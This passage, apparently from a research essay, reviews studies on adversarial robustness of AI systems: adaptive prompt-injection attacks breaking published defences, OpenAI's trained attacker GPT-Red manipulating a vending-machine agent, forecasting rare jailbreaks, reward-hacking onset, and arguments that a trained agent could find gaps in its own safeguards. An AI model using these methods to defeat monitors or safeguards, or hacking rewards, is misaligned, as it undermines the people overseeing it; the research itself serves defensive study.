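Doubling D therefore forces the attacker to put in more effort, but less than twice as much. If s were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to quadruple its training to double the attacker's effort. The exponent was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

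The defender could still come out ahead in the long run, because it trains only once, while these attackers had to start a new search for each text. Attacking the larger models also took more compute for a given amount of defence. If that trend continued, a large enough model with adversarial training would take more compute to attack than to defend. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, and they think more efficient ways of finding training examples might improve the defender's exponent.

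Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On a film-review task, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on a spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

The choice of training attack mattered as it had for the simulated robots. Models trained against the strongest of three attacks also resisted a weaker one. Training against the weakest attack, which just tries random text, gave much less protection against the strongest. It lowered the strongest attack's success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and by less on large ones.

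A defender can also use more computing power when it answers. In Go, KataGo became harder to beat when it searched more before each move. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested the equivalent for two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They let the models reason for longer, without training them against the attacks, and separately varied the attacker's resources, such as its number of attempts.

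The results depended on whether the model had a clear rule to follow. In some tasks, the attacker's success was easy to define, such as making the model give a particular wrong answer to a sum or output a set word while it read a web page. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate on these tasks usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few cases it rose first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

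On harmful requests, longer reasoning by the model did little to stop an automated attacker that could reword the request up to 25 times. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the scoring than to the model. Once the attacker has removed any sign of bad intent, the answer may be general information that the developer's policy allows but the grader still counts as harmful. That is a fair objection to the measurement, but more reasoning by the model won't help a developer where people disagree about what counts as a violation.

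Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the levels in between showed no steady improvement (16.8, 15.6 and 15.9). The team then replayed the successful prompts at the other levels. Of these, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Doubling an attacker's work is useful, but attackers who can make 23 attempts are not rare.

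The benefit also disappears if the attacker can stop the model from using its extra time. Zaremba and colleagues found that attackers could sometimes do this, more so with o1-mini than o1-preview. They point out that a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning.

### The price of a successful attack

The number of attempts is a crude measure of attacker effort because one kind of attempt can take many times as much compute as another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, proposed risk-compute curves to account for this difference. They ran each attack for up to ten steps, recorded the share of requests on which it had succeeded after each step, and plotted that share against the average number of arithmetic operations used so far. The curve yields a single figure, the compute at which the attack reaches a 50% success rate.

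The table compares three attacks. One needs access to the model's internals, another has a second language model revise each attempt, and the third, which uses the least compute, relies on ready-made templates. For each attack, the table gives the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate, in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Target | Uses model internals | Second model revises | Templates |
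|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| The same, with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed for the first attack rose 20-fold, while the compute for the template attack rose only 2.8-fold. Part of this difference comes from how compute was counted. Each step of the first attack runs the target model more than a hundred times, and the larger target has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of the 20-fold increase comes from running a larger model. The total for the template attack includes a judge model whose size stayed the same. The success rates are better evidence, and they show a similar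 contrast. The larger model resisted the first attack somewhat better than the smaller one did, but it resisted the template attack hardly any better. An attacker who is free to choose would pick the template attack because it takes less compute.

The extra safety training on Qwen3 increased the resources needed for the two less demanding attacks, but it made the model more vulnerable to the most demanding one. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted of natural-language attacks. A tester who used only the two less demanding attacks would have reported an improvement.

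Robustness also fell with each later stage of training in the Tulu 3 family. The template attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, which trained the model to follow instructions, 67% after the next, which trained it on human preferences, and 90% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. If a safeguard had passed its test after the first stage, the later training would still have made it much weaker by the time of release.

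Attackers can also avoid much of the effort by preparing attacks on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, whose internals they could read, then used them on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without reading its internals. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests, and further work on the small model didn't raise that figure.

These prices are upper limits on what an attack needs to cost. None of the three attacks adapts to the defence it faces, and Ehghaghi and colleagues expect that adaptive attacks would make the models look less robust.

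### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Developers often test a new defence by replaying a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most with previously reported attack success rates near zero, using a method chosen for each one. The defences included extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate detectors that screen the input, and checks that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

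In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed candidates, scored them by how the defended system responded, and used the scores to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attacker to a realistic amount of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They also checked the successes by hand to rule out attacks that had only exploited flaws in the scoring program.

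The adaptive search succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of them, which add instructions to help the model keep to its user's task, had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed test set, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The attack success rate against a model trained on known attacks rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant detector let through 71% of attacks.

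An attacker that knew nothing about one of the hidden checks defeated it 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a full description of the defence, the rate rose to 95%. Secrecy therefore helped somewhat, but feedback from the defended system was enough to defeat the check in most cases.

The search produced attacks that weren't in the fixed test set, so results on that set placed no upper limit on the search's success rate.

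Nasr and colleagues' results undermine the inference from a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks to a low rate against someone who is trying to break the defence. They don't show that the defences are useless. A detector that stops only careless attackers may still be worth running, as the team says of the ones it broke. The rates are not comparable between defences, because the team kept each defence's original benchmark and picked a different attack for each.

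Zhang, Zhong and colleagues made a similar comparison for web-browsing agents in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026). Some agents read a page's code as well as its image, while others see only screenshots. The adaptive attacker could use the defence's responses to revise each attack page over at most ten rounds. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times so that one lucky run would not count. The table shows the defences that had looked most effective in the two studies.

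| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions (two defences, Nasr and colleagues) | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Training on known attacks (Nasr and colleagues) | 2% | 96% |
| SnapGuard, agent reads page code | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard, agent sees screenshots | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Worked examples in the prompt, screenshots | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction, screenshots | 60.9% | 88.3% |
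| DeAction, agent reads page code | 70.4% | 74.1% |

In the web study, the attacker and its target were the same 8-billion-parameter model. The attacker's advantage came from knowing the defence and from ten rounds of feedback. The agent was also an easy target, since about 90% of the fixed attacks succeeded against it when it had no defence.

Adapting the attacks made little difference against most of the other defences, because they had already failed against the fixed pages. Several of them had blocked nearly every attack from an older benchmark, in which the malicious request is plain to see. Zhang and colleagues' fixed pages conceal the request, which was enough to defeat most of the defences without any search, whereas SnapGuard failed against attacks adapted to it.

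Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their attack pages. The attack success rate fell from about 90% to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for one type of agent and 77% for the other, so the detector had learned to flag pop-ups in general. The zero seems to have been measured on the fixed pages, since the starting figures come from the fixed test. A new adaptive search might still get past the detector.

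Human attackers did best in the study by Nasr and colleagues. More than 500 people took part in an online competition and collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%. The comparison is uneven because a crowd has many more ideas than one search program. Still, in October 2025, a developer who relied on automated testing alone would have missed exploits that people could find.

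### An attacker trained for the job

By July 2026, OpenAI had an automated attacker that did much better than people on at least one test. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company trained to find prompt injections. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained by reinforcement learning against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked and followed the rules on what a real attacker could alter, while the defenders earned one when they resisted and finished their original task. The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models, making it the largest safety training run any developer has described.

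GPT-Red can test draft attacks on the defending model and revise them based on the results before it submits a final attack. Wallace and colleagues measured the benefit of this feedback using an untrained attacker. The attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from each response than when it made the same number of separate attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. A query limit therefore describes an attacker poorly without information about whether the attacker learns between queries.

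OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a public competition in which the humans had attacked AI agents. GPT-Red had not trained on any of the scenarios, and the target was an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it out, and clearly better when it could query the target. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from practising on the target, and the rest comes from training, since GPT-Red also did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios and types of attack that GPT-Red would not.

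In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 both tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on. They progressed at a similar pace on the easy tasks, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The simulation was close enough to the live system that GPT-Red could search for working attacks there, where nobody would notice its failed attempts.

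In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of the attacker and the defender at different points in training and tested them against each other. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, and early attackers did poorly against all of them. A later attacker could therefore easily break a defender that had looked secure against the attacker from its own stage of training. An attacker that trained against a fixed defender became good mainly at breaking that defender and did worse against others. Most attackers in the robot and Go experiments also trained against a single fixed opponent, so their results may understate what a more broadly trained attacker could do.

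### Training GPT-5.6 on the weaker attacks

OpenAI then trained its next model, GPT-5.6, on GPT-Red's attacks. Part of the evaluation closely resembles the situation of a developer whose testers are weaker than later attackers. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by how often each one worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back from training one set of tasks from each area and the whole area of agentic coding, in which the model edits files and runs programs.

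On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. Training on weak attacks carried over to stronger ones, and GPT-5.6 did better than the Go programs did against new versions of the cyclic attack. Scoring errors account for some of its failures and kept any model from reaching 100%. GPT-Red produced both the weak attacks and the stronger ones, so the test measures protection against GPT-Red's better attacks. A more capable attacker might produce attacks unlike any of these.

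GPT-5.6 did better when GPT-Red attacked it afresh in the competition scenarios and could query it and revise its attacks. The success rate was below 4%, and it had fallen with each new model since GPT-5.3. Because this rate is an average over attempts, it isn't directly comparable with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1. If each attempt in a scenario had a 4% chance of success, at least one of 25 independent attempts would succeed 64% of the time. However, the exercise left out the additional protections in OpenAI's products, which a real attacker would also have to get past.

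OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's prompt injections when they are placed directly in the chat. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and now works less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks saved from the competition, except one that the grader had scored wrongly. This last result is the least informative because those attacks are a fixed set that people wrote for other models.

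OpenAI built the attacker, GPT-Red, trained the defender on its attacks, chose which attacks to hold back and scored the results. It has kept GPT-Red private, reasonably, because the model would be dangerous in other hands, but outsiders therefore can't repeat the tests. The order of training matters even more than the company's interest in the outcome. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained against GPT-Red, so the defender was the last to adapt. KataGo was in the same position after each round of defensive training, when it beat the attackers it had trained against but lost to the next one. The corresponding test would continue GPT-Red's training against the finished GPT-5.6 and measure the success rate again. The published results don't include such a test, although Wallace and colleagues plan to train stronger attackers for later models.

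In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours in an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. OpenAI counts these hours on A100 graphics processors, and a single A100 would need about 80 years to run the search. This is a far larger search than any academic group has described for a language model, but GPU-hours measure only effort. Interpreting a failed search would also require a positive control, such as running the same search on a model with a known universal jailbreak.

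## Can results from weaker attackers be extrapolated to stronger ones?

A developer who has no stronger attacker to test with can measure how success varies among the available attackers and extrapolate the trend. There are three main ways to do this.

| Method | What testers measure | What they forecast | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-gap curve | Success rates and exam scores for many pairs of attacker and target | Success rate of an attacker with a higher score | The score reflects what makes an attacker strong, and the curve keeps its shape |
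| Extreme-value forecast | How close each test query comes to causing a failure | The most dangerous query in a much larger number | Later queries come from the same distribution, and its upper tail keeps its shape |
| Held-out strongest attacker | Success rates for a series of attackers, from weak to strong | Success rate of the strongest, which they then check | The next step up in strength resembles the last one |

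The S-curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to language models predicts attack success from the capability gap between attacker and target. Its weakness is that it measures capability by exam score, which doesn't reflect special training in how to attack. They note that attackers trained against one target often transfer poorly to newer ones. But GPT-Red, which began as a copy of GPT-5.5, kept finding attacks on new tasks where GPT-5.5 stalled.

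### Forecasting the worst of 100,000 queries

A single answer to a test query shows only whether the model failed that time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the harmful output in a single answer. This shows how close each query came to producing the harmful output, even when the test recorded no failures.

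Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. From 1,000 queries, testers can read off Q(100) and Q(1,000) as the thresholds for the top 1% and the top 0.1%. They want Q(100,000). To get it, they convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line,

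ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a below zero.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Setting S = 1/n and converting the score back into a probability gives

−ln Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks the logarithm of Q by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Two more tenfold increases in n take it to −2.67 and then −1.78, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. An attacker who sent that query 100 times would have an 81% chance of getting the harmful output, even though a test that sampled each of the 1,000 queries once would very probably have found nothing.

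To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model without refusal training write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They computed the probability that each of four Claude models would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that assumes normally distributed scores. When the forecasts used 1,000 queries, their average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16 to 29.

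That is a large error, but the rule of three is far less informative, since 1,000 queries without a failure are compatible with up to 300 failures in 100,000. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 5 percentage points. A smaller, more realistic test used whole answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error was 17 points, and in 75% of cases the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

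The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model, and the forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. The method therefore applies to an attacker who makes more attempts of the same kind.

The trend line relating the danger of an attacker's worst query to the number of queries differs between attackers. Jones and colleagues forecast whether a cheaper or a more expensive Claude model would find the more dangerous query for a fixed budget. In one example, the expensive model's worst queries were more dangerous, and their danger rose faster with the number of queries. Over 223 settings, the forecasts picked the better attacker 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the true difference exceeded two orders of magnitude, they were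 right 79% of the time. But the forecasts required sample queries from both attackers, which a developer can't get from an attacker that doesn't exist yet.

### When the sample lacks a kind of input

Even when all queries come from a single distribution, a small sample can miss a rare kind that a large deployment will contain. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the model would open its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts.

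They also tested the method on a reinforcement-learning agent, rather than a language model, that must cross a grid without stepping on traps. Most layouts have no traps, but 0.15% have many. A test set of 96 layouts contains an average of 0.15 layouts with traps, while a deployment of 1,920 contains about three. The line is therefore usually fitted only to layouts without traps. If the agent's performance on those layouts is a poor predictor of its performance on layouts with traps, a better way of fitting the line won't help.

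Another of their experiments resembles the step from a red team to a stronger attacker. A language model had to keep a password secret. The researchers drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the later prompts from the other families. The average squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that, with enough queries, two distributions that are almost identical by standard measures can have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart.

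To fix this, they retrain the model so that its highest risk scores do fall on a line. This cut the squared error about 60-fold for the password and 14-fold on the grid. But they tested it only on new examples of the kinds of task used in training, so it offers no protection against a kind of attack that nobody thought to include.

### What software testers have learned

Software testers have faced this problem for longer. In fuzzing, they run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes and other faults. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares this to an ecologist sampling a rain forest, with each distinct program behaviour as a species. If many species have turned up exactly once, many others have probably not turned up at all. Statisticians use the share of inputs whose species has occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new species.

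Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that estimates of this type were reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer uses earlier results to choose later inputs. *STADS* hypothesises that the rare behaviours a fuzzer has found are a guide to those it has not yet found, but only within that fuzzer's search space. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) objects that two crashes may or may not have the same cause, and that a fuzzer's successive finds are not independent. It considers it unclear what 300 hours without a find implies about the number of vulnerabilities left.

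In *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) forecast a maximum instead of a count. Their fuzzer tests whether a program's running time leaks secrets. It runs the program on two secret inputs and measures the difference in the number of instructions executed, since a large difference could let an outsider infer the secret. They fit an extreme-value distribution to the largest differences found so far, forecast how large the maximum will become, and stop when more fuzzing seems pointless.

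They report that the forecasts never fell short and overshot by 33% to 207%. But in their introductory example, a password check, the forecast range was too low at four of the five horizons and contained the true value only at the longest, 20,000 inputs. After 3,226 inputs, for instance, they forecast a maximum difference of 42 to 76 instructions over the next 5,000, but the observed maximum was 96. This example uses a simpler distribution than the one they recommend. They also note that when the largest values follow a heavy-tailed distribution, a guarantee may be impossible.

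A change of fuzzer can invalidate any of these forecasts. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* describes a team that runs a sophisticated fuzzer for millions of iterations until it stops finding bugs. The next day, someone finds many new ones with five lines of Python. The article concludes that the curve depends more on the fuzzer than on the product, and that only short- or medium-term extrapolation is possible.

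### An exploit that takes 50,000 hours to find

A simple model shows why a test can say so little about a longer search. Suppose an attacker needs c_i hours on average to find exploit i and has the same chance of finding it in every hour. The probability of finding it within c hours is then

1 − exp(−c/c_i).

Suppose the warehouse robot's safeguard has one exploit, with c_i = 50,000. A red team that searches for 1,000 hours finds it with probability 1 − e^(−0.02), or 2%. An agent whose search is equivalent to 100,000 red-team hours finds it with probability 1 − e^(−2), or 86%.

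A second safeguard with no exploit would always pass the 1,000-hour test, while the first passes 98% of the time. A regulator who initially gave even odds that a safeguard had the exploit would still put the chance at 49.5% after a clean result. The red team would have to search for about 150,000 hours to have a 95% chance of finding the exploit.

When a safeguard has several exploits, the test results can show a trend to extrapolate. The next table gives the expected number of exploits found in three safeguards. Each safeguard has four exploits that take an average of 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 hours to find, and the safeguards differ only in how many 50,000-hour exploits they have.

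| Hours of search | No 50,000-hour exploit | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 100,000 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 12.6 |

Up to 1,000 hours, red teams find about one more exploit in each of the three safeguards for every tenfold increase in search. Extending that trend to 100,000 hours predicts about five exploits in each. The forecast is nearly right for the safeguard with one hard exploit, slightly too high for the safeguard with none, and far too low for the one with ten. No red team could detect the difference between 3.0 and 3.2 exploits in a single campaign. The forecast works only if the undiscovered exploits follow the same spacing as the known ones, which restates Böhme's hypothesis.

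Real fuzzing campaigns similarly need increasing amounts of computing power to find new bugs. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk examined campaigns on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the known bugs in half the time, but finding each additional new bug within 24 hours might require doubling the number of machines again. Patching makes extrapolation harder because it removes the easy exploits that testers could use to estimate a trend.

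Language models follow the same mathematics. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts k. Averaged over all the requests, however, success follows a much slower power law,

−ln(average success rate) ≈ A × k^(−b).

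A small number of very resistant requests causes the difference. The exponent b depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero, so testers can estimate it from the spread of success rates without making all k attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception, and the average success rate against it rose faster than any power law. This fits the explanation because the model had no very resistant requests.

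A smooth average can therefore predict results well across a large set of targets but poorly for a single safeguard. In the model, the probability of finding a particular exploit rises from 10% to 90% as the search grows 22-fold, which for the 50,000-hour exploit means from about 5,300 to 115,000 hours. Testers comparing attackers whose search effort differs a hundredfold would see this rise as a sudden jump.

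The hours are also specific to the attacker. Multiplying them by 100 is right for an agent that searches like the red team but 100 times faster. If the agent searches differently, each exploit has a new c_i, which we can't determine from the red team's record.

### Holding out the strongest attacker

Testers can measure how well their extrapolation works by leaving out their strongest attacker, forecasting its success from the weaker ones' results, and then running it. The simulated robots allow a rough trial of this method. For the SA-PPO controller on Ant, a straight line through the rewards under the five weaker attacks, spaced evenly in order of strength, predicts a reward of about 2,170 under PA-AD, the strongest attack. The actual reward was −1,296. The even spacing is arbitrary because the attacks are ranked but have no numerical strength. Even so, testers who tried this would have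 learned not to trust the trend.

The closest published tests don't check a forecast made from weaker attackers against results from stronger ones. Panfilov and colleagues held out the most capable targets, not the most capable attackers. OpenAI held out the stronger attacks when it tested GPT-5.6 but did not forecast the result.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tests extrapolation to a larger, held-out model when the agent is itself learning. It studies reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. The tasks were programming exercises with a known loophole in the grading. The paper defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts use the loophole. Its simulator tracks how likely the model is to solve, cheat on or fail each exercise, and learns from real training runs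 how each outcome changes those probabilities.

A simulator fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters forecast the onset for a model with 4 billion under eight training plans not used in the fitting. Its typical error in the median onset was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model. Measuring how often a model cheats before training was not enough to predict the onset, because some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it.

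This is encouraging evidence that results from a small model can predict those from a larger one. However, the two models worked on the same exercises with the same loopholes, and a detector could recognise the cheating. *SimHack* forecasts when a known exploit will take over, which is easier than forecasting whether a more capable agent will find an unknown one.

### When the curve breaks

The best-known evidence for sudden changes is a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, who varied reinforcement-learning agents' network size, training time, precision of action and observation noise across a diverse set of environments. More capable agents often earned more of the specified reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that the study found phase transitions in some environments. These were capability thresholds at which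 the agents' behaviour changed in kind and their true performance dropped sharply. Testing a monitor on agents below such a threshold would have exposed it to none of the behaviour above it.

Later work has not established this as a general law. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that when language models are trained against a learned reward, the gap between measured and true reward grows predictably with optimization. But across studies, even the direction of the effect varies. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' performance on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, though never zero. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the rate of reward hacking on 38 held-out cases fell from 55% to 39% and then 32% across successively improved agents.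 Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, however, found more exploitation after reinforcement learning for reasoning.

None of these later experiments repeats the one by Pan and colleagues, and most of them measure how often a model takes an easily available shortcut. They are good evidence against assuming that more capable agents always cheat more, but much weaker evidence that there is no capability threshold at which agents would start to defeat a well-defended system.

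A curve can also stop being accurate when an attacker gains a new action. Suppose an update lets the warehouse robot choose how to stack its parcels. Before the update, the robot could not put a tall parcel in front of its own scanner, however long it trained, so c_i for that exploit was infinite. Afterwards, c_i may be a few hours. The earlier curve would have been accurate until the update.

Sometimes the curve is misleading because the search has stalled. The Go attackers that got stuck during training made three versions of the defended system look more robust than they were. Testers who fit a trend to such results may mistake a flat stretch for a limit on what attackers can do. Jones and colleagues raise a related concern that searches optimizing for failures can miss them by exploring the wrong kind of input or by stopping at a mediocre solution.

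Finally, human attackers may keep their best exploits to themselves. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models someone who has found a jailbreak and can use it now or save it for a more capable model. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every h months. Its value if it works grows by one unit each time model capability doubles, which takes τ months. Waiting Δ months is then worth

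U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

and the best delay is h/ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative. The essay takes 4.3 months for τ, from measurements of the length of task that AI agents can complete. With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait 13 months. The jailbreak would then have a 47% chance of still working but be worth four times as much, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value.

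The model assumes that attackers plan ahead and that developers fix the jailbreaks they discover. The essay has no data on how many jailbreaks people are saving, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are saving them. If they are, the attacks seen so far are a biased sample, and a forecast based on them will be too low for the period when models are most capable.

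### Where smooth trends have held

Defenders of extrapolation can point to several trends that held over a wide range. The extreme-value forecasts covered up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. Jailbreak success followed a power law in the number of attempts for several commercial models. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computing power at every stage of adversarial training. Dismissing these trends just because they could break would be unreasonable, especially when the alternative is to guess.

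In each of these cases, though, the attacker did more of the same kind of search. The worst surprises in the robot and Go experiments came from attackers that searched differently, in several cases with little or no extra computing power.

Theory doesn't supply a universal curve either. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) prove that when one party has roughly the square of the other's computing resources, at least one of two things is true of every learnable classification task: a single attack fools every defender with the smaller budget, or some defence withstands every attacker with the smaller budget. For tasks with many valid answers, they construct a case just below that quadratic gap in which neither is true, under standard types of cryptographic assumption. The outcome depends on the task's structure, so it can't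 be predicted from the ratio of computing power alone.

Extrapolation is still useful to the warehouse operator. The testers' cameras recorded the robot's speed near people in all 3,000 attempts, so the operator could fit a line to the runs that came closest to the speed limit and estimate how often the robot would exceed it in another 300,000 scenes of the same kind. But if the testers always loaded the robot evenly, the estimate would not account for the tall parcel.

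## Could the contained agent search harder than any red team?

A warehouse robot that stacks its own parcels during training could come across the tall-parcel exploit that its testers missed, because over millions of varied deliveries, some loads will block the scanner. The robot would then be searching its own safeguard for flaws more thoroughly than the red team the operator hired.

The general argument that this will happen has four premises:

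1. The agent meets the safeguard in every training episode, so it may make far more attempts than the testers.
2. Reward steers those attempts towards any gap that pays.
3. A more capable agent considers options that its testers did not.
4. One gap is enough.

The robot can make far more attempts in training than the red team makes in testing. Suppose that on each delivery the robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on a manoeuvre that defeats the monitor. The red team would have a 3% chance of seeing the manoeuvre in its 3,000 attempts, while the robot would use it about 100 times in ten million training deliveries. If each round of training doubled the odds of the manoeuvre, 17 rounds would raise its frequency from one delivery in 100,000 to more than half of all deliveries.

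### Where the argument comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the main ideas on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what tends to happen when developers forbid one bad behaviour at a time. An agent picks the strategy that scores highest, X. The developers dislike X and penalise it. The agent's new best strategy looks acceptable, so they carry on. As the agent becomes more capable, it can use more strategies, and the highest-scoring one is now X′, a close variant of X that narrowly avoids the penalty.

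In Yudkowsky's example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy starts planning to give them heroin. When the programmers penalize that, it turns to cocaine. When they penalize every listed drug, it looks into developing a new one. When they penalize any AI that forces drugs on people, it eventually plans to pay humans to do it. In the warehouse example, if the engineers forbid tall parcels on the robot's left side, the fastest remaining policy may be to stack two short ones there.

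Yudkowsky expects this pattern only under three conditions. The agent must be searching for whatever produces a result, so that a near-copy of a blocked strategy still scores well. The setting must be too rich for the developers to describe all the near-copies, and they must lack an exact definition of what they want. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that none of the other eight squares serves the same purpose. KataGo's patches fit this account. The rule against early passing covered every case of the mistake, while training on ring positions left KataGo open to close variants.

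In the comments under the article, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, agreed with most of this but drew a different lesson. He thought a system that maximizes one thing while avoiding a list of exceptions looked so hopeless that people seemed unlikely to build it. Yudkowsky replied that even the designs Christiano preferred would probably end up maximizing something over a rich space of options. The warehouse robot is a small version of the design Christiano thought hopeless, yet it is plausible because a reward for deliveries and a speed limit are both easy to write. The trained robot may not strictly maximize anything, but its training selects policies by their score.

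Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in a domain when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. To a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable in its play, although the novice knows that it won't reach out and tip the board over. An uncontainable agent needn't be cleverer than its testers. According to Arbital, it may just search a part of the strategy space that people find difficult. The Go attacker that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs did this.

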